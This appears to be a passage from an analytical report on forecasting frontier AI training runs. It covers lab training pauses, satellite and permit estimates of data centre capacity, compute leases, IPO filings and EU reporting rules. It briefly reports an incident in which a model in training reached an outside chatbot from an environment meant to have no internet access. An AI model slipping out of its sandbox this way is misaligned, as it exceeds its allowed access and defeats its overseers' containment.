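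| Anthropic's higher-risk environments | Post-training | Mostly, by 31 August | 31 August |
| Anthropic's next base model | Pretraining, before it began | Not as of 1 December | 26 October, in a filing |

The earliest hint came on 30 July, when Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the breach had forced the company to pause its own model training. He didn't say which phase of training or for how long. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development of Astra, its next major model, until the right safeguards were in place.

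OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its "largest planned frontier RL run" was still on hold. Smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported on 1 September that the large run had restarted on 28 August, with some smaller experimental runs still waiting. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI prolonged a run that was under way or delayed the start of a new one, because "planned" suggests that the large run had not begun before the pause, while "restarted" suggests that it had.

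Some of the slowdown continued after the pause. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning that involves tools on its stronger models, and it estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored. If the extra compute comes from the same cluster as the training run, later runs will take longer than earlier ones of the same size.

The September pause followed another escape. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that a model in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that OpenAI had meant to have no internet access. OpenAI announced the pause within days but took much longer to announce its end. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on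 1 October, 11 days after it stopped. OpenAI disclosed this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A careful outsider would therefore have believed for three weeks that the pause was continuing, and by the end would have overestimated its length threefold.

It is unclear whether OpenAI also stopped pretraining in September. The Press Trust of India quoted the company's plan to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use". If "with tool-use" applies to the whole list, pretraining could have continued. The October statement mentions only reinforcement learning and inference, which fits that reading. A headline saying that OpenAI had paused training was therefore a weak reason to change a pretraining forecast.

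Anthropic's pause was narrower. For several weeks it withdrew the higher-risk environments from the reinforcement learning of unreleased models, and most reinforcement learning had resumed by the time it disclosed this on 31 August. Observers would not have detected the pause from Anthropic's release schedule, because it released a new model, Fable 5.1, at about the same time. *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* infers that this model had finished training well before.

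Only one of the announced delays clearly affected pretraining. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company delayed pretraining its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January", in an essay quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). He gives better security for the model's weights and better alignment as the main reasons, and says no incident prompted the decision. The run had not started, so the word "paused" in the post's title is misleading. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that small-scale research continues and that Anthropic will wait longer if its safeguards aren't good enough in January.

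If nothing else changes, postponing a run's start delays its completion by the same amount. A three-month run that starts in January 2027 would end in April. But conditions may well change, since Anthropic could have more chips by January or settle its recipe by then, and either could shorten the run.

The prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, ahead of its stock market listing, mentioned a delay of "more than a month" to a new base model, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, covered the delay as news five weeks later, on 30 November. The Tech Trenches post objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the actual one. The objection is fair because, although Anthropic has legal reasons not to invent a delay in a prospectus, outsiders have only the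 company's word for its length.

### Failures that never become public

Outsiders usually learn of a successful run because it leads to a product, but a developer can abandon a run without having to explain it. Suppose closed companies start 20 large runs and abandon four. If outsiders eventually learn of all 16 successes but only one failure, they will count one failure in 17 runs, or 6%, when the true rate is 20%. The rate of confirmed failures is therefore a lower bound, and outsiders don't know how far it is below the true rate.

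Adding every anonymous account of an abandoned run to the count could make it too high. Reporters have more reason to write about a disappointing run than a smooth one, and a model can look abandoned shortly before its release, as Orion did.

The same bias affects recorded run lengths. If a developer abandons one attempt after two months and completes a second in three months, it may well report a training time of three months. An outsider who saw the cluster start up for the first attempt and expected a three-month run would forecast completion two months too early. The six largest runs in Epoch AI's table all produced models that their developers announced, and those figures would not include any failed attempts before them.

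The 2026 disclosures are also a poor sample of interrupted runs. OpenAI and Anthropic described their pauses after security incidents had already drawn attention, and a pause for safety reflects better on a company than a month lost to a software bug. Anthropic disclosed its three-day rollback only because it was explaining its response to a later problem. A developer that loses three weeks of pretraining to an unstable model has no similar reason to disclose it.

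## Satellite images, permits and power contracts

A developer can't easily hide the data centre it uses for training, though it can keep a failed run secret. The largest sites cover hundreds of acres, give off a lot of heat and need permits from local governments. Analysts use this evidence to estimate how many chips a site has and when they became available.

The most detailed public record is Epoch AI's database of 99 data centres, which together have 15.7 GW of IT power, the electricity available to the computers, excluding cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI estimates that the database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%, so a developer may well be training a model at a site that isn't listed.

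### From a photograph to a chip count

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a procedure that starts with finding the site. A company announcement or news report usually gives at least a county, and free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites show large areas of recently cleared land. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's analysts found a clearing there and compared its buildings with those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Unlike a warehouse, an AI data centre has cooling equipment outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation nearby.

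The analysts then buy sharper images, ideally with pixels of 30 centimetres or less, to identify the type of cooling equipment and count the units and their fans. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so its cooling capacity indicates how much power the computers can use. Epoch AI has fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its size and the number and diameter of its fans. At Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model estimated their combined capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit for the site lists a flow of cooling water that converts to about 212 MW.

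Two formulas turn cooling into power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Cooling overhead is needed because the cooling equipment also removes heat from lighting and power supplies. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power capacity to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better information about the site.

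The last step goes from power to chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead)

This overhead covers the other parts of the servers and the network, and for Nvidia's GB200 servers it is a factor of 1.74. Each building at Stargate Abilene, OpenAI's site in Texas, has 103 MW of IT power. A GB200 chip draws up to about 1,200 watts, or 2.1 kilowatts with the overhead, so one building can hold about 49,000 of them. Each chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so a building can hold the equivalent of roughly 125,000 H100s.

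Analysts usually can't see which chips a data center uses, so they infer the type from what the owner was buying, assuming that chips go into use one quarter after they are sold. A wrong guess can distort their estimate of the site's computing capacity, because chips differ in how much computing they do per watt. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated in early November, puts Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana ahead of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1,037 MW of IT power against 946 MW. But Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle had less computing capacity, 818,000 H100-equivalents against 1.1 million, because it believes the site runs on Amazon's less efficient Trainium2 chips.

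### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI says about 80% of its IT power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Even if a forecaster got everything else right, an error of that size would put the estimated length of a 110-day run at 154 or 79 days.

Product specifications suggest that the cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two, but Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large in practice. The model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the other figures Epoch AI had for comparison. This range somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on the same figures. The estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where Epoch AI learned the true cooling capacity, but that is a very small sample.

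Colossus 2 is a better test. The Decoder reported in 2025 (*Semianalysis says Colossus 2 puts xAI ahead of Meta and Anthropic*) that SemiAnalysis estimated the site's cooling capacity at about 200 MW, enough for roughly 110,000 GB200 chips. SpaceX's later stock-market filing listed the first cluster at about 110,000 GB200s and 210 MW.

The worst errors come from misidentifying the equipment. When Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 GW, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious external fans, so the cooling model doesn't work on them. New Carlisle, one of the two largest sites in the database, has this design, so Epoch AI relies on filings, outside reporting and what it knows about the chips to estimate its capacity.

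Several independent estimates are much better than one. Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power per building at Abilene, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is more cautious about how much images can reveal. An analyst can count cooling fans but can't tell how fast they turn. Chillers may be indoors, the power plant may be miles away, and a nearby substation may serve another customer. Clouds can hide a site, and a new high-resolution image can cost several thousand dollars. For Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's older Memphis site, the report gives a range of about 200 to 500 MW from Epoch AI's calculations, while the published figure is 300 MW. It concludes that images are better for following construction than for measuring computing. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's database,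 so the report isn't fully independent of Epoch AI's work.

### When does a building start working?

Analysts rarely see when a building starts operating, so Epoch AI assumes it does so 150 days after the roof is complete, or later if the cooling or power equipment isn't there by then.

That is often too early. At New Carlisle, the roof of building 11 was complete by 10 May 2025, but Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* first counts the building as operational on 23 December, more than seven months later. For buildings 17 and 18, Epoch AI added four months to the usual five because cooling equipment and other work were unfinished.

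Some of the other clues, such as parked cars, are weak. Epoch AI treats tidy rows of cars as a sign that builders have left and staff have arrived. It judged that two Abilene buildings weren't yet fully running in March 2026 partly because few cars were parked outside. The Federation of American Scientists considers vehicles poor evidence of activity because they show only that people are probably on site. In this case, though, a later statement supported Epoch's judgment. Oracle, which owns the chips, said a month later that 200 MW was operational at Abilene, which matches the first two buildings alone.

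Infrared video is much stronger evidence. On 31 August 2026, a drone filmed six tent-like halls and the gas plant beside them at Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio. Only four of the six halls had hot roof vents. The plant was running at about 69% of its capacity, close to the two-thirds expected with four of six halls running. So four halls were drawing power, although the video couldn't show what their chips were computing.

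Companies' statements often make construction progress harder to judge. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reported that New Carlisle had become "fully operational" in October 2025, when Epoch AI counted seven of about thirty planned buildings running. The Federation of American Scientists found a starker mismatch at Khazna's 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed that even the foundations were unfinished, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but it also delayed the opening from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026.

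### What permits add

Permits show what a developer intends to build before construction is visible in satellite images. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so a data centre normally needs an air permit, and the application lists the number of generators and their capacity. Developers often size their generators to carry the whole site, so the total capacity is a useful estimate of the site's peak power. This estimate is becoming less reliable because the largest AI sites increasingly have far less backup capacity than their load. Gas turbines also need air permits, and the applications may include blueprints and the number of planned buildings.

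Construction filings sometimes also give an expected completion date, but these dates tend to be early. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a filing listed building 4 for completion by March 2026, but Epoch AI now estimates that the building started operating in late May.

Companies may build less than their permits allow, or install equipment without a permit. SpaceXAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus 1, but an aerial photograph in spring 2025 showed 35. A forecaster who relied on the permit would have underestimated the site's power supply by more than half.

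### Power contracts, grid requests and turbines

Under a power purchase agreement, a company commits to buying electricity from a particular plant, usually for many years. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood links Microsoft's Wisconsin site to an agreement for 250 MW of solar power. A solar farm doesn't have to be near the data centre and can't run it at night, so the site still depends on the grid. The agreement is evidence that Microsoft expects to use a lot of electricity, but provides little evidence of when.

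A request for a grid connection can be more informative if it is far enough along. In May 2025 the Memphis utility said it was supplying 150 MW to Colossus 1, and that SpaceXAI had asked for another 150 MW, which it expected to deliver in the autumn. A substation for the extra power was already under construction. A request at this stage is fairly good evidence of when the power will arrive.

Most power requests are much less certain. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) describes "phantom data centers", whose developers have asked for power without firm plans to build. Applying costs little compared with building a data centre, while waiting for a connection can delay one for years, so it makes sense to apply early, in several places, and for more power than the project may need. If one site gets its connection first, the developer can drop the others.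 Adding up the requests would then count the same project several times.

Some real projects also shrink or stall. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but moved that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft then took the neighbouring 900 MW site. In Wilmington, Ohio, the planning commission postponed a decision on an Amazon data centre because the commission had unanswered questions.

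SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* gives an idea of the gap between planned and built capacity, though SynMax sells satellite tracking of data centres and has an interest in making other sources look unreliable. The company says it tracks 372 GW of capacity and that about 10 GW came online in what seems to be the ten months to June 2026. At that rate, 372 GW would take about thirty years. Some of it may already be running, but most of it can't come online soon.

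Gas turbines on the site are a better signal of timing, because a developer that buys them is trying to avoid the wait for the grid. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, reports that Colossus 1 powered up in September 2024, four months after its first mobile generators arrived. The strategy has since spread. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that the developers of OpenAI's Stargate sites are building 6.8 GW of their own generation.

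At Prometheus, however, the gas plants became the bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* records five tent halls as structurally complete in May 2026, but none as operational until the end of August. Farther north, a dozen finished tents still needed power plants. In early September, one of these plants had all its turbines in place but none running. Epoch AI doesn't expect the last six tents to operate until July 2028, when another plant should be ready. Applying the 150-day rule to their roofs would give a date about two years too early.

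Forecasts based on turbine orders can also be too late. In 2025 SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* reported that Solaris, the main supplier, expected to have more than 1.1 GW of turbines running for SpaceXAI by the second quarter of 2027, including about 240 MW at Colossus 1. Epoch AI calculates that Colossus 2 had enough generation for about 900 MW of IT power in June 2026, nearly a year earlier. Turbines can also create legal problems. The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* notes that SpaceX warned investors that injunctions or revoked permits could hurt its AI business.

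Batteries store power but don't generate any, so they are at most a sign that a developer is getting ready to connect the computers. At Colossus 2, the battery facility was connected by early September 2025, and Epoch AI believes the first cluster was online by mid-October. At Prometheus, batteries were in place near the tents by March 2026, more than five months before the tents began operating.

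### Five projections and what happened

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) named five sites that would "likely" reach 1 GW of total facility power during 2026, and gave a month for each. The site records give IT power, so to convert to total facility power, the fourth column of this table multiplies it by 1.2 for New Carlisle, Fayetteville and Prometheus and by 1.4 for Colossus 2. For Abilene, the column uses 147 MW per building.

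| Site | Projected month for 1 GW of facility power | IT power in that month | When facility power passed 1 GW | Latest IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 626 MW | March 2026 | 1,037 MW |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 239 MW | June 2026 | 1,246 MW |
| Fayetteville | March 2026 | 321 MW | Not reached; no further growth projected | 636 MW |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | 368 MW | Not reached; projected for July 2027 | 676 MW (estimated) |
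| Abilene | July 2026 | 412 MW | November 2026 (estimated) | 824 MW (estimated) |

None of the five data centers met its expected month. New Carlisle was about two months late, Colossus 2 about four, and Abilene three or four if the estimate is right. Prometheus is projected to be more than a year late. With a ratio of 1.3, which Epoch AI called typical in 2025, Prometheus would cross the threshold in April 2027, still eleven months late.

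The forecast for Fayetteville, Microsoft's site near Atlanta, overestimated the site's final size as well as how quickly it would grow. Epoch AI had called it a borderline case. The site opened its second pair of buildings in June 2026, and according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, no more growth is planned, which leaves it at roughly 760 MW of facility power.

The forecasts for other quantities have had mixed accuracy. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and by late November it estimated that the site had 1.475 million. But it expected the Wisconsin site to be fully operational by September 2027, and its *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now gives the second quarter of 2028.

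All five forecasts of when sites would reach 1 GW were too early, partly because Epoch AI dates each milestone to the earliest point at which it expects a site to have crossed the threshold. Forecasts made this way should be early more often than late, even without late turbines or equipment that takes months to test. A forecaster using these dates could reasonably add three or four months to the central estimate and allow for a delay of a year. This correction is rough because it comes from only five sites in a single, unusually hectic year.

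SynMax's test of a larger group gave a similar result. In September 2025, an industry database listed 168 projects, totalling 11 GW, as due online by June 2026. Only 5.5 GW opened on time. SynMax also claims that its own estimates identified the worst cases. Of the 12 projects whose reported dates fell before SynMax's earliest plausible date, it says 11 were late. The page is less clear about accuracy at SynMax's median date, which the text describes as near 50% and the table gives as 69% by capacity. The finding that only half the capacity opened on time is more useful because it relies on SynMax's record of what opened but not on its model.

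Scoring Epoch AI's forecasts against its own database is partly circular, because it estimates many of the opening dates with the same methods as the forecasts, so a consistent mistake would affect both. Outside evidence supports some of the entries. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft's newest AI 'superfactory' opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025) gives October 2025 for the start of operations at Fayetteville, the same month as Epoch AI. On 10 September 2026 Oracle said it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings, totalling 618 MW. That averages 103 MW per building, the same as Epoch AI's figure.

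The opening dates for the last two Abilene buildings are less certain. Epoch AI estimated them by assuming that building 8 would take as long as building 3 had from a similar stage. It counted seven months, based on building 3 opening in April, but elsewhere on the same page it dates that opening to late May. Using eight months instead would move building 8's opening to late November.

The database also lags. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* shows that Abilene's figure didn't rise to 618 MW until 28 October, seven weeks after Oracle's statement. Four days later, on the estimated opening date, it rose to 824 MW without any new confirmation. A forecaster should check whether the latest figure comes from an observation or from a projected date that has passed.

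### The gigawatt claim at Colossus 2

On 17 January 2026, Musk posted that Colossus 2, the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world", was operational and would be upgraded to 1.5 GW in April, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk's xAI brings 1GW Colossus 2 AI training cluster online*. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported, however, that satellite images showed only about 350 MW of cooling.

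Epoch AI's estimate for the site, 946 MW from June through September, is close to Musk's figure but describes the site at least five months after his post. The two figures may also measure different things. Musk didn't specify whether his gigawatt referred to the servers, all the computing equipment or the whole site, and the choice changes the number by more than half.

| Measure | January 2026 | June 2026 | Late November 2026 |
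|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 210 MW | 830 MW | about 1,090 MW |
| IT power | 239 MW | 946 MW | 1,246 MW |
| Whole facility, at a peak PUE of 1.4 | 335 MW | 1,324 MW | 1,744 MW |

In January, Colossus 2 was far short of a gigawatt, whether Musk meant facility power or IT power. It had probably reached a gigawatt of facility power by June, but its IT power was still slightly below that in September. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* gives the older site 340 MW of IT power, and even including it, the January total would have been about 810 MW of facility power. The April upgrade was also late. In early April, Epoch AI put the site at 490 MW of IT power, or a little under 700 MW for the facility.

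Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* bases its 946 MW estimate partly on SpaceX's own figures. It takes the server power in SpaceX's filing, including a planned expansion of "over 400 additional megawatts", and multiplies the total by 1.14 to cover other computing equipment. Epoch AI's own calculations support about 850 MW based on the cooling and 900 MW based on the power supply. These are close enough to 946 MW to make the expansion believable, but they don't confirm the exact figure.

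### The earliest possible start

Capacity estimates indicate how early a run of a given size could have started at a site. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about three times the size of Grok 3's, would need about 408,000 H100-equivalents to finish in 90 days at 35% utilisation and 90% running time. The middle column below gives the first date on which each site had that many, according to Epoch AI's record. The outer columns assume that the true capacity was 1.4 times higher or lower.

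| Site | Capacity 1.4 times higher | Epoch AI's estimate | Capacity 1.4 times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | June 2025 | December 2025 | March 2026 |
| Prometheus | January 2026 | January 2026 | November 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | April 2026 | April 2026 | June 2026 |
| Abilene | May 2026 | May 2026 | September 2026 |
| Fayetteville | October 2025 | June 2026 | June 2026 |

Because buildings open in batches, the same error in capacity can move the date by ten months at one site and not at all at another. The date also depends on the 90-day limit. Fayetteville had 388,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, so a developer willing to wait 95 days could have started eight months earlier than the date in the middle column.

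The limit applies only to a run that uses one site with all its chips available from the start. A developer could start earlier by training in the first buildings and adding the others later, as the Olmo 3 team did on a much smaller scale. Connecting several sites for one run, or using a data centre that Epoch AI hasn't found, would also allow an earlier start.

With those exceptions, the limit can rule out some forecasts. Abilene had only about 255,000 H100-equivalents in February 2026, so a run of 10²⁷ FLOP that started there that month would have taken 144 days, which rules out a forecast of 90 days. If a run started at New Carlisle on 23 December 2025 and used the whole site, it could not plausibly finish before about 11 March at normal utilisation.

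A training run could start much later than the earliest possible date, or there may be no such run. Several companies can share a site, as they do at Colossus 2, and a busy data centre may be serving customers or running experiments instead of doing a final training run.

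## Compute leases, company filings and reporting laws

Even when a data centre is clearly operating, outsiders may not know whose models it runs or whether it is being used for training. Leases and stock-market filings sometimes name the customer and, less often, the type of work. Several laws also require developers to tell governments about their models, but little of that information becomes public.

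### Colossus 1 changes hands

Elon Musk's xAI built Colossus 1 in Memphis to train its Grok models. The Tech Capital (2026) reports that construction took 122 days and that the site has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, including H100s, H200s and GB200s. In May 2026, Anthropic announced that it was leasing the entire site. Earlier that year, a forecaster could reasonably have counted all of those chips towards the next Grok.

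Bloomberg published an explanation the following month. *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* (Ludlow, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said that SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced models on three campuses working as one cluster. The connections between Colossus 1 and the other two campuses caused delays. *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1*, Bug.hr's Croatian summary of the Bloomberg report, says that the other sites were more than ten miles away and that ageing network equipment made the delays worse.

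The mix of chips was another problem. In a large training run, faster chips have to wait for slower ones, so the cluster runs at close to the speed of its oldest hardware. SpaceX's newer sites use more uniform equipment. The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* concludes that SpaceX leased the site because it couldn't make the site work for Grok, not because it had spare chips.

SpaceX probably had other reasons to rent the chips out. Bug.hr also reports that monthly downloads of the Grok app fell from more than 20 million in January, a figure inflated by a controversy over generated images, to about 8.3 million in April, so SpaceX gave up less by renting them out. SpaceX was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and having a large tenant would have helped the sale.

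Reports of the lease often say that Colossus ran at 11% utilisation, against about 40% at rival companies. The 11% figure seems to describe xAI as a whole rather than Colossus alone. ActuIA, a French AI news site, traces it to an internal memo that Business Insider obtained, in which xAI's president, Michael Nicolls, called the rate "embarrassingly low". The memo covered roughly 550,000 chips. Baxtel, a data centre directory, also gives 11% as xAI's overall rate.

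Colossus 1 had about 40% of those chips. The company's average would be 11% if Colossus 1 ran at 5% and all the others at 15%, but also if Colossus 1 ran at 20% and the others at 5%. It is also unclear whether the average includes idle chips. A forecaster shouldn't assume 11% for a run on one of the newer sites, where the hardware is more uniform. If the true rate there were 22%, a forecast based on 11% would be twice the run's actual length.

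Anthropic's announcement said the chips would "directly improve capacity for Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers", in a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity*. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* also says that Anthropic is using the site for inference, or running finished models for customers. Mixed hardware matters much less for inference because each group of chips can process its own customers' requests without waiting for the rest.

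Within about two years of Colossus 1's opening, its owner, xAI, combined with SpaceX, Anthropic replaced the Grok teams as its main user, and its purpose changed from training to serving customers. None of this would have been visible from above, because the buildings and cooling equipment could have stayed the same.

The user of the leased capacity could change again, because SpaceX's prospectus describes a cloud agreement that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The largest training runs on record took about that long, so a tenant that received notice on the first day of a run would barely have time to finish it. Musk has also claimed a right to take the capacity back if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, but the two companies have not jointly confirmed such a clause, according to ActuIA.

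Leasing chips to serve customers can free other chips for training. If Anthropic moved existing customers to Colossus 1, it could use the chips that had been serving them for a training run. But Anthropic had been struggling to meet demand, so the new capacity may instead have gone to customers it could not previously serve.

### A bigger cluster can mean a smaller run

Most developers divide their computing among experiments, final training runs and serving customers, and they rarely publish how much goes to each. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $2 billion on computing to serve customers in 2024, in addition to the research spending described earlier.

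| Use of OpenAI's computing, 2024 | Estimated spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments and other research | $4.5 billion | 64% |
| Final training runs | $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Serving customers | $2 billion | 29% |

The research total depends on an accounting assumption. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) derives it from two figures reported by The Information, $3 billion for "compute to train models" and $1 billion for the amortisation of research computing. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI was writing off the research hardware over two years, so the $1 billion was half the hardware's cost and the total was $5 billion. If the write-off period was four years, the total would be $7 billion.

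These are also shares of a whole year's spending, so they don't show how much of the hardware a run uses while it lasts. A developer that puts 30% of its chips on a final run for three months uses only 7.5% of its annual capacity, though the run could take up most of one data centre during those months.

Growth in a company's computing can be a poor guide to the size of its next training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research computing nearly doubled in 2025, to a projected $9 billion. Yet GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released that February. Each earlier GPT generation had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before.

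Epoch AI's explanation is that post-training had become a better investment than pretraining. Until recently, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The techniques behind reasoning models, which appeared around September 2024, made extra post-training far more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that they let a developer get the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, pretraining spending falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training spending stays at $2 million. The estimate is based on limited data, and the reduction varies between benchmarks.

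Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't apply the new post-training techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because it lacked the time for the extra experiments and data, with Anthropic's models already beating OpenAI's at programming. OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model. Developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, but more of it went to experiments.

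A forecaster would have been badly wrong to assume that a larger budget meant a larger run. On the same chips at the same utilisation, a tenfold cut in pretraining compute shortens a 90-day run to nine days. If GPT-5 reused GPT-4o's base model, as SemiAnalysis claims, there was no new pretraining run to forecast.

Other leading models fit the same pattern as GPT-5. The compute used to train the largest models was growing about fivefold a year, a rate that would multiply it by 56 over two and a half years. But Epoch AI found that most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, so the best models often didn't come from the biggest training runs.

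Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. Post-training compute had been growing so fast that it would soon be a large part of the total, and further gains would then require more compute overall. Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, though it said a shortage of good data or of reinforcement learning tasks, among other things, could prevent that. OpenAI doesn't normally publish its training compute, so outsiders can't easily check the prediction.

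### What securities filings say about training

Companies that sell shares to the public have to describe their large contracts and main business risks. The contracts show when computing capacity should arrive. Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, is unusually useful because the company had signed so many of these contracts.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes the filing's passage on SpaceXAI. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029. It expected to have all the capacity in December 2026 and to pay about $3.1 billion a month from then, about two and a half times the $1.25 billion a month in the earlier agreement described in SpaceX's prospectus.

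Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about $1.5 billion a month. The SpaceXAI contracts alone should cost about twice that a month from December.

Anthropic plans to start pretraining its next model in January, so the new chips could plausibly be for that run. But the contracts quoted so far don't specify what the chips will be used for, and Anthropic's only public statement about the purpose of Colossus 1 concerned subscribers. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* also reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. That may rule out some of its rented capacity for those models, depending on how much control the provider allows.

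Some contracts are easier to find in the other party's documents. Cape Fear Advisors lists a July filing by the data centre company TeraWulf that records a twenty-year lease of about 401 MW in Kentucky, with delivery in 2027 and 2028. A reported $6.8 billion deal with the cloud company CoreWeave appears in a CoreWeave press release but in none of its securities filings. Forecasters who add up capacity from different companies' filings also have to avoid counting the same chips for both the owner and the tenant.

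Filings contain much less information about training schedules. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), Anthropic told investors that training a frontier model can take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars. This is consistent with every estimate in the record of past runs, so it doesn't help choose between them.

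Anthropic's prospectus lists the delay to its next base model among the risks to its business, as Tech Trenches notes, but the widely quoted passages give neither the old start date nor the new one.

NDTV's syndicated report *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* opens by saying that Anthropic "paused training" for more than a month. Readers could easily take this to mean that a training run had stopped and perhaps already resumed. Someone who read it that way in October would have expected the model to be in training by November. Five weeks later, Amodei's essay put the start of training in January at the earliest, as Johnson reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

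The filing also affects how to interpret Amodei's public call for the industry to "pace the frontier" by slowing down together. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a post by the blogger thezvi, paraphrases the company's position as a refusal to slow down alone. Anthropic would admit outside evaluators by itself, but would take the other measures only if they applied across the industry. This seems to conflict with a delay that Anthropic imposed on itself, but the two are compatible if the delay was a decision about one model's safeguards and not a general policy of training more slowly. In that case, a forecaster should move the start of this run but has no reason to add six weeks to every later one.

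Investors want to know about risks, so a prospectus is more likely to mention that a training run is late than that it is on time. A prospectus that mentions no delay is therefore weak evidence that training is on schedule, and even weaker if a delay of a few weeks would make little difference to the company's results.

### What developers must report by law

Regulators could in principle know much more than investors. The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a dated notice of training. Providers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the day a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP or the day they know that it will.

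A large run passes that threshold soon after it starts, in less than four days on the worked example's cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. Suppose such a provider notified the Commission on 1 March because its model had just crossed the threshold. The model would have crossed it between 15 February and 1 March, so the run would have started between about 11 and 25 February. That would be a better estimate of the start than almost anything available from outside the company.

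But providers plan their computing in advance, according to the Act's preamble, so they normally know before a frontier run begins that it will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. The two-week notice period can then start before training does, and a notice on 1 March might describe a run planned for April. The notice isn't public. The Commission must publish a list of models that it classes as posing systemic risk, but the list doesn't have to include training dates.

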